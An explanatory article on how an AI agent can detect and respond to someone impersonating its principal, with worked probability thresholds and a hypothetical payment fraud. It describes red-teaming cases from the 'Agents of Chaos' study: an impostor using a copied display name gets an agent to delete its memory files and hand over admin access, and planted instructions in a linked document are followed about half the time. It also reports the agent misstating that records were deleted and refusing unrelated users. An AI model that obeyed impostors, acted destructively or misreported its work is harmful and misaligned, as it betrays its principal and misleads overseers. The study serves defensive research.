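# What an AI agent should do after detecting that someone is impersonating its principal

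## What does it mean for an agent to detect an impostor?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as an email account, a payment system or a command line, that let it act in the world. People give agents access to their mail, invoices and files. This makes agents a target for an old kind of fraud in which someone pretends to be the boss and asks for money or documents. An agent that detects the pretence must then decide how to respond, with options ranging from refusing the request to reporting it to the police. Each option does some harm if the agent is wrong and the message really came from the boss.

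An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The deployer is whoever set up the agent and its permissions, and may also be the principal. A requester is the sender of the message in question, whoever that turns out to be, and an impostor is a requester who falsely claims to be the principal. Sources differ in how they define and name the principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts Anthropic, "operators" (roughly, deployers) and users all as principals. Some security researchers use the term "owner" instead.

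In a hypothetical case, a finance director named Dana has an agent that her employer set up to handle her mail and prepare payments. Dana is the principal, and her employer is the deployer. The agent receives a chat message under Dana's name, from an account it has no record of, with a request to pay $48,000 to a new supplier account.

This kind of impersonation is common. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to divert a payment. It cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Only investment fraud cost more. The trade news site CyberScoop reported that most of this fraud went through wire transfers.

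### Names, logins and quizzes

A displayed name is very weak evidence of who is writing, since on many chat services anyone can change theirs to "Dana" in seconds. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers attacking live agents tried this with an owner's name on Discord, and the agent accepted it in a new private channel. The account ID is better evidence. On Discord, it stays the same when the displayed name changes, so Dana's agent could compare it with the ID on file, provided its software passes the ID along.

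The software around an agent matters because the model receives text in labelled slots and has no other way to see who is writing. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the application sets the label on each message, and the "user" label is also a catch-all for data that the developer wants to give the model. If the software around Dana's agent puts every incoming chat message into the user slot, a stranger's message has the same default authority as Dana's own. If the same message arrives as the output of a tool that reads the chat, it has no authority by default.

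Logins are stronger evidence, but a thief who has Dana's password and her phone would still pass. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard, treats authentication as a check that a claimant controls one or more authenticators, such as a password or a hardware key. Passing the check gives what NIST calls "reasonable risk-based assurance" that the claimant is the same person who logged in before.

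A stronger key does not always help either. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack* (2025) describes a gap in the standard that lets someone who has logged in at a low level of assurance add a higher-level authenticator to the account. An attacker with a stolen password could therefore add their own high-security key, which would then be the strongest credential on the account.

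*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a gateway checks every message before the agent's tools act on it. Each message carries a code computed with the user's secret key from the user's identifier, the session, the text, the time and a single-use number. The gateway recomputes the code and rejects any message whose timestamp falls outside a 300-second window or whose number it has seen before. A message from a stranger who only types Dana's name would fail this check, but the design assumes that nobody else has Dana's key.

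An agent could ask the requester questions that only Dana should be able to answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tried a version of this on five models. A user claimed to be the model's developer, then asked the model to write questions to test the claim. All five models rejected the claim when it came without support. Claude declined to set a test it couldn't mark, and ChatGPT set one but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote the questions, graded the answers and accepted the claim, although the answers came from published information and general engineering knowledge. The study reports one outcome per model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, this kind of test is generally weak because an impostor can find the answers, for example by reading Dana's mailbox to learn the names of her suppliers.

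Even if the agent were certain that Dana wrote the message, it could not conclude that she is authorized to have this action performed. Kodathala treats identity and authorization as separate questions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that run agents, describes a similar case. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewing it means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. Conversely, a requester who is not Dana may have her permission.

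### Four situations behind one suspicious message

The simplest explanation of the $48,000 message is that an outsider sent it from an account that looks like Dana's, and Dana still controls her real accounts. In that case, the agent can stop this payment by refusing to make it, and an ordinary message to Dana's mailbox will probably reach her.

An account takeover is different because the impostor writes from Dana's own account, so the account identifier and the login both suggest that the messages come from her. The impostor can read any warning sent to that account and reply that everything is fine. The agent needs to reach Dana through a separate channel that was set up before the incident and that the impostor is unlikely to control, such as a phone number on file. Refusing one payment also leaves most of the danger in place, because the impostor can still write to Dana's colleagues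 or her bank from her mailbox.

A message may also claim that the real principal is the impostor. An agent risks ignoring its principal if it believes a false claim of this kind, and obeying a thief if it dismisses a true one. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher wrote to two agents from a personal email address, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief now held the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging the disputed account.

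Anthropic has a rule for a similar problem, in which text in a user's message purports to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Claude should be wary of such text when it would unlock new behaviour, but can be less wary when it would make Claude more cautious. Under this rule, Dana's agent would treat the message's two requests differently. Making no payments for an hour would do little harm, at least once, even if the request came from a stranger. The agent should be wary of the request to ignore Dana's known accounts and take orders from a new address, because it sounds cautious but would give control to whoever wrote the message.

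The remaining situation involves no fraud. Dana's assistant, or a relative, uses her account with her permission. The writing style is off and the login comes from an unfamiliar device, so the message may look exactly like a takeover. Whether the request is legitimate depends on what Dana allowed. The nearest formal treatment, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), concerns software. It defines a delegated identity by what its holder may do on a principal's behalf, not by what the holder is, and requires each further handover to narrow the set of permitted actions. An assistant with permission to answer Dana's mail may not have permission to add a supplier. But human arrangements are looser than software ones, and Dana may have given her permission in person, leaving the agent no record of it. An alert to the company's security team would then put an assistant who did nothing wrong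 under suspicion, and might reveal a broken rule about sharing passwords.

### What the agent has to go on

In all of these situations, the agent has evidence about who wrote the message, which it can use to estimate the probability that the writer is an impostor. We say the agent has "detected" an impostor when that probability is high enough to act on.

The account identifier is usually the best evidence. The message in Dana's name comes from an unknown account, which is strong evidence that she didn't send it, although people do lose phones and open new accounts. The channel also matters, so a chat message is odd if Dana has always sent payment instructions by email. The content is weaker evidence than it looks. New bank details and a demand for speed are typical of fraud, but suppliers do change banks and finance directors are sometimes in a hurry. A conflict with earlier instructions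 can be stronger evidence. If Dana said last month that no new supplier gets paid without a purchase order, either the requester doesn't know her rule or Dana has changed her mind, and the agent can ask her which.

These pieces of evidence can all mislead at once. An impostor with access to Dana's mailbox automatically has the right account and channel, and can copy content from old messages, so several reassuring signs may be worth little more than one. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar mistake in the two agents that rejected the claim about stolen accounts. Each agent took the other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

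The agent also has to divide its probability among several explanations. For the $48,000 message, most of it should probably go to an outsider, with some left for Dana on a new account and a little for an assistant. A single "impostor score" leaves out these distinctions, which the agent needs to choose a response. For example, messaging Dana's mailbox makes sense if the sender is an outsider, but is useless or even harmful if someone has taken over the mailbox. How high the probability must be before the agent acts depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A false alarm here means treating the real principal, or someone the principal has authorised, as an impostor.

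### The possible responses

| Response | What it does | Whom it reaches | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Turns down the request | The requester | Mostly: it can carry out the request later |
| Hold | Pauses the requested action for a limited time | Nobody, unless the agent announces it | Yes, though a missed deadline stays missed |
| Warn the principal | Reports the message through a separate channel | The principal | No, but a second message can correct it |
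| Containment | Ends sessions, revokes credentials or locks an account | Everyone who uses the account, including the principal | Partly, and often only with a person's help |
| Alert the security team | Hands the matter to the organisation's security staff | The organisation's staff | Partly: it can withdraw the alert, but staff may have acted |
| Contact the authorities | Reports a suspected crime | Officials outside the organisation | Hardly: it can correct a report but not take it back |

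Escalation means passing the matter to someone other than the requester, such as the principal, a security team or the authorities. The agent can keep a record of the messages whichever row of the table applies.

Even a warning can be hard to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists sending an email, along with deleting a file, as an example of an action that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Containment is complicated too, because stopping work and revoking access are separate operations, as OpenAI's enterprise guide explains. Ending a task may leave a working access token at another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. If Dana's agent only revoked the impostor's access, a transfer the impostor had already started could still go through.

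The agent may choose by itself only those responses that fall within its scope of autonomy, the set of actions it has authority to take without asking again. That scope may not include everything the agent is technically able to do. An agent that manages Dana's mailbox may well be able to change her password, but the enterprise guide warns that a tool connection is not permission to use everything the tool can do.

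### The Agents of Chaos study

*Agents of Chaos* is useful here because its agents had real tools and received messages from real strangers. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory files, scheduled tasks and software tools. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents talked to people mainly through Discord and also had email accounts. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files containing their own instructions.

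Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break these agents, including by impersonation. The paper describes eleven main cases. Most show something going wrong, though in one, two agents worked out together how to download research papers. The paper also describes five cases in which the researchers' attempts failed. Kodathala counts seven of the eleven main cases as fundamentally failures of identity or authorisation.

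The agents seldom started anything without a person prompting them, even though the framework by default gave them a chance to check for work every half hour. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run before an upgrade on 10 February. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would warn its owner unasked.

The study gives no other rates either. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. Several of them tried and failed to pass as an agent's owner before one attempt succeeded, and they did not write up every failure, so the published cases don't give a success rate. The set-up was also unusually exposed. In the web version of the study, Shapira and colleagues note that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents are not meant for several users at once and that untrusted people should not have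 direct access to their channels. A company agent like Dana's ought to have better protection, though anyone who has her address can email her.

Kodathala did measure refusal rates, by turning cases from the study into eight attack scenarios and running 15 models on them. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Eight scenarios is a small set, and the tests were meant to evaluate Kodathala's own security product. The figures also count only refusals, so a model that refused every attack would score 100% even if it told nobody about them.

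## How sure must the agent be, and what does a false alarm cost?

The agent needs to be more certain for some responses than for others. Holding a payment for an hour does little harm if the request is genuine, so a slight suspicion can justify it. Reporting a genuine request to the police could put an innocent person under investigation. Doctors face a similar choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before they start chemotherapy.

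The rule behind this takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a response costs F if the requester is genuine and saves B if the requester is an impostor, both compared with simply carrying out the request. If the probability of an impostor is p, the response saves p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × F. The saving is larger than the cost when

p > F / (F + B).

Pauker and Kassirer brought this threshold into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to B. If a response would do as much harm in a false alarm as it would prevent in a real impersonation, the probability of impersonation must be above 50% to justify it. If it would prevent nine times as much harm as it would do, the threshold is only 10%.

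Suppose this time the $48,000 request comes from Dana's own account, so any impostor must have taken over the account. All figures for Dana in this section are invented.

| Response | F: cost if Dana sent the request | B: saving if an impostor sent it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment and phone Dana | $20 | $48,000 | 0.04% |
| Lock Dana's account | $5,000 | $45,000 | 10% |
| Report a crime to the police | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% |

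The $20 covers a short delay and a few minutes of Dana's time. A lock makes her lose a day's work, but it prevents $45,000 of further theft from the account, on top of the $48,000 payment. The police report has a high F because of the harm to anyone the police wrongly investigate, and a low B because the money may be gone by then.

Each B assumes that the response works. A hold saves $48,000 only if someone uses the pause to find out who sent the request. Otherwise the payment goes out an hour late. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client to keep a secret. It did not properly check that the secret was gone. A response like that has a large F and a B close to zero, so only a probability near 1 could justify it.

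### From a flag to a probability

To use the rule, the agent needs an estimate of p. Suppose an impostor sends one in 1,000 requests like this one, and the agent's checks flag 95% of these false requests and 1% of genuine ones. A flagged request is then about 9% likely to be false, not 95%, because genuine requests are so much more common.

Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are false and the agent flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are genuine, and the agent flags 1% of those, which is 999. That makes 1,094 flagged requests, of which 95 are false, or 8.7%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads

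P(false | flag) = P(flag | false) × P(false) / P(flag).

The answer is low because genuine requests are so common that even 1% of them far outnumber the false ones. The base rate is the share of requests that are false before anyone looks at the evidence, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Axelsson with formalising the problem for security alerts, and they still consider it a main reason security staff receive so many false alerts.

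A probability of 8.7% is far above the threshold for the hold, just below the one for the lock and far below the one for the police report. So the agent holds the payment and phones Dana on the number it has on file. Suppose she denies sending 98% of false requests. She also denies 1% of genuine ones, perhaps because she forgot or because her assistant sent the request with her permission. She then denies about 93 of the 95 false requests and about 10 of the 999 genuine ones. A request that she denies is therefore false with probability 93/103, or about 90%, which is above the threshold for the lock and, by a smaller margin, the one for the police report.

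If Dana confirms the request instead, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Paying would then lose $92 on average, which is still more than the $20 cost of another check. It is therefore worth asking a second person to approve a payment this large, provided the impostor is unlikely to control both people's answers.

### Why the phone call usually comes first

A response that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. The following comparison covers two ways of handling the 1,094 flagged requests, leaving aside the $48,000 payments, which the agent stops in both cases.

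If the agent locks the account after every flag, it prevents $4.3 million of further theft (95 × $45,000). But it also locks out 999 genuine users at a cost of $5 million, so the policy loses about $720,000 overall. If the agent phones first and locks only after a denial, it stops two fewer thefts but still prevents $4.2 million of theft. It wrongly locks out about 10 genuine users instead of 999, which costs $50,000, and the calls cost another $20,000, so this policy saves about $4.1 million overall.

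These calculations assume that the impostor does nothing harmful during the call. At a probability of 8.7%, this assumption hardly matters, because an immediate lock loses money anyway. If other evidence has already raised the probability to 50%, an immediate lock saves $20,000 on average, while phoning first saves about $22,000 minus the average loss during the call. Phoning first is therefore worse if the delay would cost more than about $4,000 in a real takeover. If money is already leaving the account, it is better to lock first and phone afterwards.

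### How often real detectors are wrong

The closest test to Dana's case comes from Meta. Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, built an AI agent that judges whether someone has hijacked a business's advertising account. It looks up evidence such as the age of a linked website, payment patterns and the past behaviour of whoever created the ads. On 397 hard cases labelled by experts, the agent found 92% of the takeovers, but it also wrongly accused 138 accounts, so only a quarter of its accusations were right. Human reviewers were right in about half of their accusations but missed nearly half of the takeovers.

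One of the agent's typical mistakes was to treat advertising agencies that had permission to use an account as hijackers, much as Dana's agent might mistake her assistant for a thief. Another was to confuse hijacked accounts with accounts whose real owners were breaking Meta's advertising rules. That error matters because Meta helps owners recover hijacked accounts but penalises owners who break the rules.

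Palma and colleagues then kept the agent as an investigator and gave the final decision to a separate system of learned rules and probabilities. This removed 97 of the 138 false alarms but missed 13 more takeovers. Whether that is an improvement depends on the response. With Dana's figures for a lock, avoiding 97 false alarms saves $485,000 and missing 13 more takeovers costs $585,000, so the original agent is slightly better. With her figures for a police report, the stricter system is much better. A deployer who uses one cut-off for every response will therefore have the wrong cut-off for at least one of them.

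When attacks are very rare, even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a detector for phishing emails sent from hijacked employee accounts. It caught 87.3% of these emails and raised only one false alarm for every 277,000 emails employees sent, but only 23.3% of its alarms were correct.

The wording of a message is much weaker evidence than either of these systems had. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (Hamid, Jha and Rahimi, 2026) scored emails with word lists for cues such as urgency, trust and greed. One version of the model caught 86% of malicious emails but also flagged 51% of genuine ones. Malicious emails were therefore only 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as genuine ones, so a flag would raise a 0.1% probability of impersonation to about 0.17%. Most of the malicious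 emails were spam and general fraud, so the cues might work better or worse on a message that imitates Dana.

A deployer can deal with many false alarms in advance because they have a few ordinary causes. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a detector that checks whether an email's address fits the organisation it claims to come from. The detector flagged 250 of 90,155 genuine emails, typically because a company had used an outside mailing service or a related company's domain, or someone had written on its behalf from a personal address. Exempting the ten most frequent senders removed 216 of these false alarms. Each exemption covered one address claiming one identity, so it did not let that address pass as anyone else.

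In cloud accounts, people with unusual working patterns are most at risk of a false alarm. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attributes about 38% of its system's false alarms to legitimate travel abroad, 31% to automated software jobs and 21% to administrators working after hours. The false-alarm rate fell from 6.7% to 4.1% once users could announce trips and maintenance in advance and the system judged automated jobs by separate standards. Dana could also tell her agent about a trip, though she should use a separate channel.

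### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm often harms someone other than the person who benefits from catching fraud. Wells Fargo froze more than a million customer accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged possible fraudulent deposits. According to the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, affected customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. In its 2022 case against the bank, the regulator called the freezes unfair because "lesser restraints were available". A bank that counts only its own losses would leave this harm to customers out of F and set its threshold for freezing an account too low.

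The IRS, the US tax authority, uses holds on an even larger scale. Its filters flag tax returns that thieves may have filed in someone else's name to collect the refund. TIGTA's *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, found that 52% of the returns flagged in the 2024 processing year were legitimate. Most flags were therefore false alarms, even though the 2.4 million legitimate returns caught in calendar year 2024 were only 1.4% of all returns filed. The other flagged returns can't all be counted as fraud either, since by late December the IRS had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000 of 4.4 million cases.

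The IRS first checks flagged returns without notifying the taxpayer, and over two years it cleared 955,000 this way. Other taxpayers had to prove their identity, after which the IRS took 13 days on average to process the return. The IRS accepts so many false alarms because a missed theft is much worse for the taxpayer, who then waits about 18 months for the IRS to resolve it. If F is 13 days and B is 18 months, the threshold is about 2%. It would be higher if F included the time taxpayers spent proving their identity, which TIGTA did not measure.

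That time can be long, and some people never get through. At the end of 2020, California suspended 1.4 million unemployment claims over possible fraud and told 1.1 million people to verify their identity. By the following February, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, about 409,000 people had verified their identity, 454,000 had never opened the email, and 71,000 had given up or failed. Only 67,000 claims were known or suspected fraud. The public broadcaster KQED, citing a state audit, reported that around 140,000 legitimate applicants, about 20% of those who tried to verify themselves in the system's first two months, could not do so.

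Dana's agent should therefore not treat an unanswered call as a denial. If she is in a meeting, she will miss the call whether or not she sent the request. The probability therefore stays at about 8.7%, which still justifies the hold but not the lock.

A false alarm can also harm other people. If Dana's assistant sent the request with her permission, a lock stops his work too, and an alert may make him a suspect. A police report may name the owner of the new supplier account, who has no connection to the agent and may not learn of the accusation for months. Neither can easily correct the agent's mistake, because neither knows what the agent has reported.

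### What happens when there are too many alerts

A single alert takes little of a security team's time, but the team can read only so many. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed four years of network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. Its nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which a router later handled automatically. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had a harmless explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. The centre runs an unusually open network, so a company might see a different mix. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from network alerts.

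Dana's agent could add noticeably to a workload like this. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a working rate of 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, one analyst would need about 91 hours to review the agent's 1,094 flags and find the 95 false requests.

Overloaded people also make worse decisions. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope by silencing whole groups of alerts, or by looking only at those with a high severity label. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, whose participants practised on a set of alarms in which either 52% or 12% were true. All of them then judged a set in which 32% were true. Those who had practised on the 12% set caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. The F of an alert should therefore include both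 the time someone spends reading it and the greater chance that they will miss the next real one.

Ranking alerts by risk lets analysts start with the riskiest and work down until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that scores each alert by its severity and by how many, how varied, how rare and how irregular the related alerts are. Across eight datasets, mostly from test networks, a true alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranked by severity alone. An agent can make ranking easier by including its estimated probability of impersonation and its reasons with each alert.

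### Where the threshold rule falls short

The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows the base rate. Organisations count the impostors they catch, but as *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) points out, the number they miss is unknown. The agent can at least try several values. With the same checks and the same phone call, Dana's figures become:

| Base rate | Probability after a flag | Probability after a flag and a denial |
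|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 48% |

Holding the payment and phoning Dana is worthwhile in every row. Before the call, the lock passes its 10% threshold only at the highest base rate, but once Dana denies making the request, it passes in every row. The police report misses its threshold at the lowest base rate even after her denial. An agent that is unsure of the base rate can therefore be confident about the hold, but it should be much more careful about reporting to the police.

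The base rate also differs between kinds of request. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends estimating it separately for different requested actions. It also suggests limiting some checks to high-value decisions, where a larger share of requests may be false. For Dana's agent, that could mean closely checking payments to new suppliers but not checking her lunch orders.

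Any measured detection rate goes out of date as impostors learn what triggers a flag and avoid it, so the 95% will fall. Dana may also deny fewer than 98% of false requests, since *SoK* (2024) cites research in which users often failed to recognise malicious sign-in attempts. Suppose 20% of false requests are confirmed, because Dana isn't paying attention or the impostor controls her phone. A confirmed request then has a 1.9% chance of being false, instead of 0.2%, and paying it loses about $900 on average.

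An attacker may also want a false alarm. Someone who knows that the agent is quick to lock accounts could send it clumsy fake messages in Dana's name to shut her out on the day her invoices are due. Frequent false alarms could teach her to approve everything without looking. Both are reasons to prefer responses that do little harm when someone triggers them on purpose.

Some harms are hard to value in dollars, such as a wrongful accusation against Dana's assistant or the security team seeing her private mail. In these cases it can help to start with a threshold and use the formula to find the ratio of harm to benefit that it implies. A threshold of 80% for a police report means that one false report is as bad as four correct reports are good. Dana, her employer and her assistant may disagree about that ratio, but they can discuss it without putting a dollar value on anyone's reputation. They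 should do so before an incident, because if the agent picks the threshold by itself, it also decides whose losses count. Even when the probability passes the threshold, the agent still needs authority to act.

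## Is it enough to refuse, and should the impostor be told why?

There is a good case for refusing and doing nothing else. If Dana's agent declines to pay the $48,000, the money stays where it is. The agent accuses nobody, so if Dana's assistant sent the request with her permission, he isn't wrongly accused. The agent also doesn't show her mail to a security team or the police. It needs no extra permission to refuse, whereas most other responses might exceed its authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires an agent to stay within its agreed scope of autonomy even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. And if the refusal was a mistake, the agent can still make the payment later.

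This argument depends on the impostor asking only once, but trying again takes almost no effort. Suppose the agent catches 95% of false requests, as in the earlier example, and treats each one as new. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After 14 attempts it is just over half. This calculation understates the risk because it treats the attempts as independent, while a real impostor can learn from each refusal.

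### An impostor who came back

In one *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher repeatedly asked the agent Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash found the requests suspicious, refused to deal with the researcher any further and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

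On 10 February 2026, still using Chris's name, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. Shapira and colleagues report that this time Ash relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation. It began to comply with a request to shut down the system, then followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with, so the attack also destroyed evidence. The researcher renamed Ash and used new instructions to reassign administrative access.

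The refusal did not carry over because the private channel began without the earlier conversation, which contained the suspicious requests and Ash's refusals. OpenClaw loads an agent's instruction files into every conversation, but Ash's suspicion was not in them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's fixed user ID to the agent's standing instructions, so the agent can check it in every channel. They call this a partial fix, because it depends on the platform. A Discord ID doesn't help the agent decide whether an email is genuine.

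A stored warning could add to this protection. It should identify the impostor by account ID, since a warning about "Chris" would also make the agent refuse the real Chris. It should also record what the impostor asked for and when, which requests the agent must now refuse, and who can lift the warning. The impostor must not be able to lift it by sending another message in the principal's name.

Impostors can also open new accounts, so the warning should cover Dana's name as well as the account that misused it. Until she clears the matter up, the agent should use a separate channel to confirm any payment request made in her name from an unfamiliar account. One known attempt makes another more likely, so the agent should also be more suspicious of such requests. If the impostor has taken over Dana's own account, the warning should cover that account, and the agent should not accept confirmations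 from it until someone has reached her another way.

The warning also has to survive the attack. Ash could rewrite its own files, so a warning stored there would have been deleted with everything else. It would be safer for the deployer to keep warnings where the agent can add entries but not delete them, and to have the software load them into every new conversation.

Outsiders must not be able to edit them either. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to add to its memory file a link to an online document that the researcher could change. Ash followed the instructions planted there about half the time. Someone with that kind of access to Dana's agent could list the real Dana as an impostor.

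### An agent that could not stop replying

A second case involved no impersonation but shows a different weakness. Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but Alex dismissed the offer and demanded more. Ash then deleted the researchers' names from its memory files, showed Alex what it had removed and eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. It couldn't leave, because only a server administrator could remove it.

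Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, yet replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing. Each reply gave Alex something more to use. For example, Ash said that the record was gone when the names were still in the current conversation, and the researchers treated this as a lie. An impostor who keeps an agent talking can look for similar statements to exploit.

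When Ash tried to stop, it also refused to help users who had nothing to do with the dispute. For over an hour it kept promising to leave, until Chris told it that it could stay.

A mute function enforced by the software would solve much of this. It could withhold messages from one account for a limited time and save them for the principal to read, while the agent kept working for everyone else. OpenClaw already suppresses the fixed reply an agent gives when a routine check finds nothing to do. Suppressing a similar reply to incoming messages would at least let an agent stay silent.

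Muting an unknown account would rarely do much harm, but if the agent mutes Dana's own account because it suspects a takeover, a false alarm would cut her off from the agent. A deployer should treat muting her account as a form of containment and decide in advance whether the agent may do it.

### What should the refusal say?

The agent can refuse without replying, give a neutral refusal, or say that it suspects impersonation. For the $48,000 request, the options might look like this:

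| Reply | What an impostor learns | What the real Dana learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very little, since the message may simply be unread | Nothing, so she may think the payment is on its way |
| "I can't pay a new supplier from a chat message. Please use the approval form." | This route won't work | How to get the payment made |
| "This isn't Dana's usual account, so I think you may be impersonating her." | Which check failed, and that the agent is suspicious | Why the agent refused, but not what to do next |

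Silence reveals the least, but it is hard on a genuine requester with a deadline. It also fits poorly with the *Model Spec*, which says that an assistant should be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction. Silence makes more sense once the agent has refused and the same unknown account keeps writing.

An explanation can help an impostor plan the next attempt. Ash's first refusal named Chris as the person with authority, and the researcher then posed as him. The researcher probably already knew who owned Ash, but a stranger could have learned it from that reply. If Dana's agent says the account is wrong, the impostor knows to target her real one. If it says the amount is over a limit, the impostor can ask for several smaller payments.

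The *Model Spec* includes both neutral and explained refusals. When a user tells a car-sales assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, the recommended answer is "Sorry, I can't do that." In another example, a user pastes in an article with a hidden instruction to forward private emails. The assistant points out the instruction and says it won't send anything unless the user asks again. That is sensible when the user is genuine and the suspicious text came from somewhere else, but if the user is the suspected impostor, they can just ask again.

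There is still a good argument for explaining. Most flagged requests in the earlier example were genuine, so most people refused without an explanation would have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has also moved towards openness in general. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a September 2025 change that should make refusals more helpful and transparent, and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" that was added to the *Model Spec* in August 2026.

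But Dana mainly needs to know how to get her payment approved, and the agent can tell her that without saying which check she failed. The neutral reply in the table does this by pointing to an approval form. Mentioning the form is safe if submitting it requires something the impostor is unlikely to have, such as Dana's hardware key. The agent should not offer to call a number the requester supplies. It also should not reveal the number on file, because an impostor could then try to hijack it.

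The neutral reply works best if the agent gives it to everyone who asks for the same thing, including Dana on her usual account, because an impostor then can't tell from the reply whether the agent suspects anything. The agent can give Dana the full explanation through a separate channel.

### The ban on tipping off

US banks have to keep a similar secret. A bank that suspects money laundering or fraud may have to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed one. A customer who knew could move the money or destroy records before investigators arrived. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but the bank can still refuse the transaction and ask the customer questions about it.

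Dana's agent could make the same distinction. It can tell the requester that it won't make the payment, but not mention that it has alerted the security team. If someone has taken over her account and learns of the alert, they may hurry to steal what they can or delete the messages that show what they did.

The analogy fails for Dana. The customer in a bank's report is often the suspect, but Dana is probably the victim, and hiding the suspicion from her would harm her. The legal ban also protects a report that the bank has made to the government. If the agent has reported nothing, its silence protects no investigation and may only confuse a genuine requester. Congress imposed secrecy on banks, but an ordinary agent has no comparable authority to keep secrets from its principal.

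### Keeping the impostor talking

Instead of refusing, the agent could play along, hoping to delay the impostor or learn something useful. People who do this to online fraudsters call it scam-baiting. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022) describes it as a kind of vigilante activity in which volunteers waste scammers' time to protect other possible victims.

Language models are good at keeping scammers talking. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (Bajaj and Edwards, 2023) reports a month-long experiment that drew in more than 250 real email fraudsters. The ChatGPT-based systems got more replies and longer conversations than the control.

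Later systems have obtained information that banks can use. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports on a system that posed as a victim and wrote to 2,638 email addresses linked to scams. In 466 cases (17.7%), the scammer revealed details of an account for receiving stolen money. Half of these disclosures took more than 3.3 days. Only 21.5% of them came within 24 hours, so about 4% of all attempts produced an account within a day.

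Dana's agent would usually gain less from continuing the conversation. The most valuable information in that study was the account that receives the money, and the impostor has already included one in the $48,000 request. Talking for longer might reveal a second account, but the agent already has the most useful detail to pass on.

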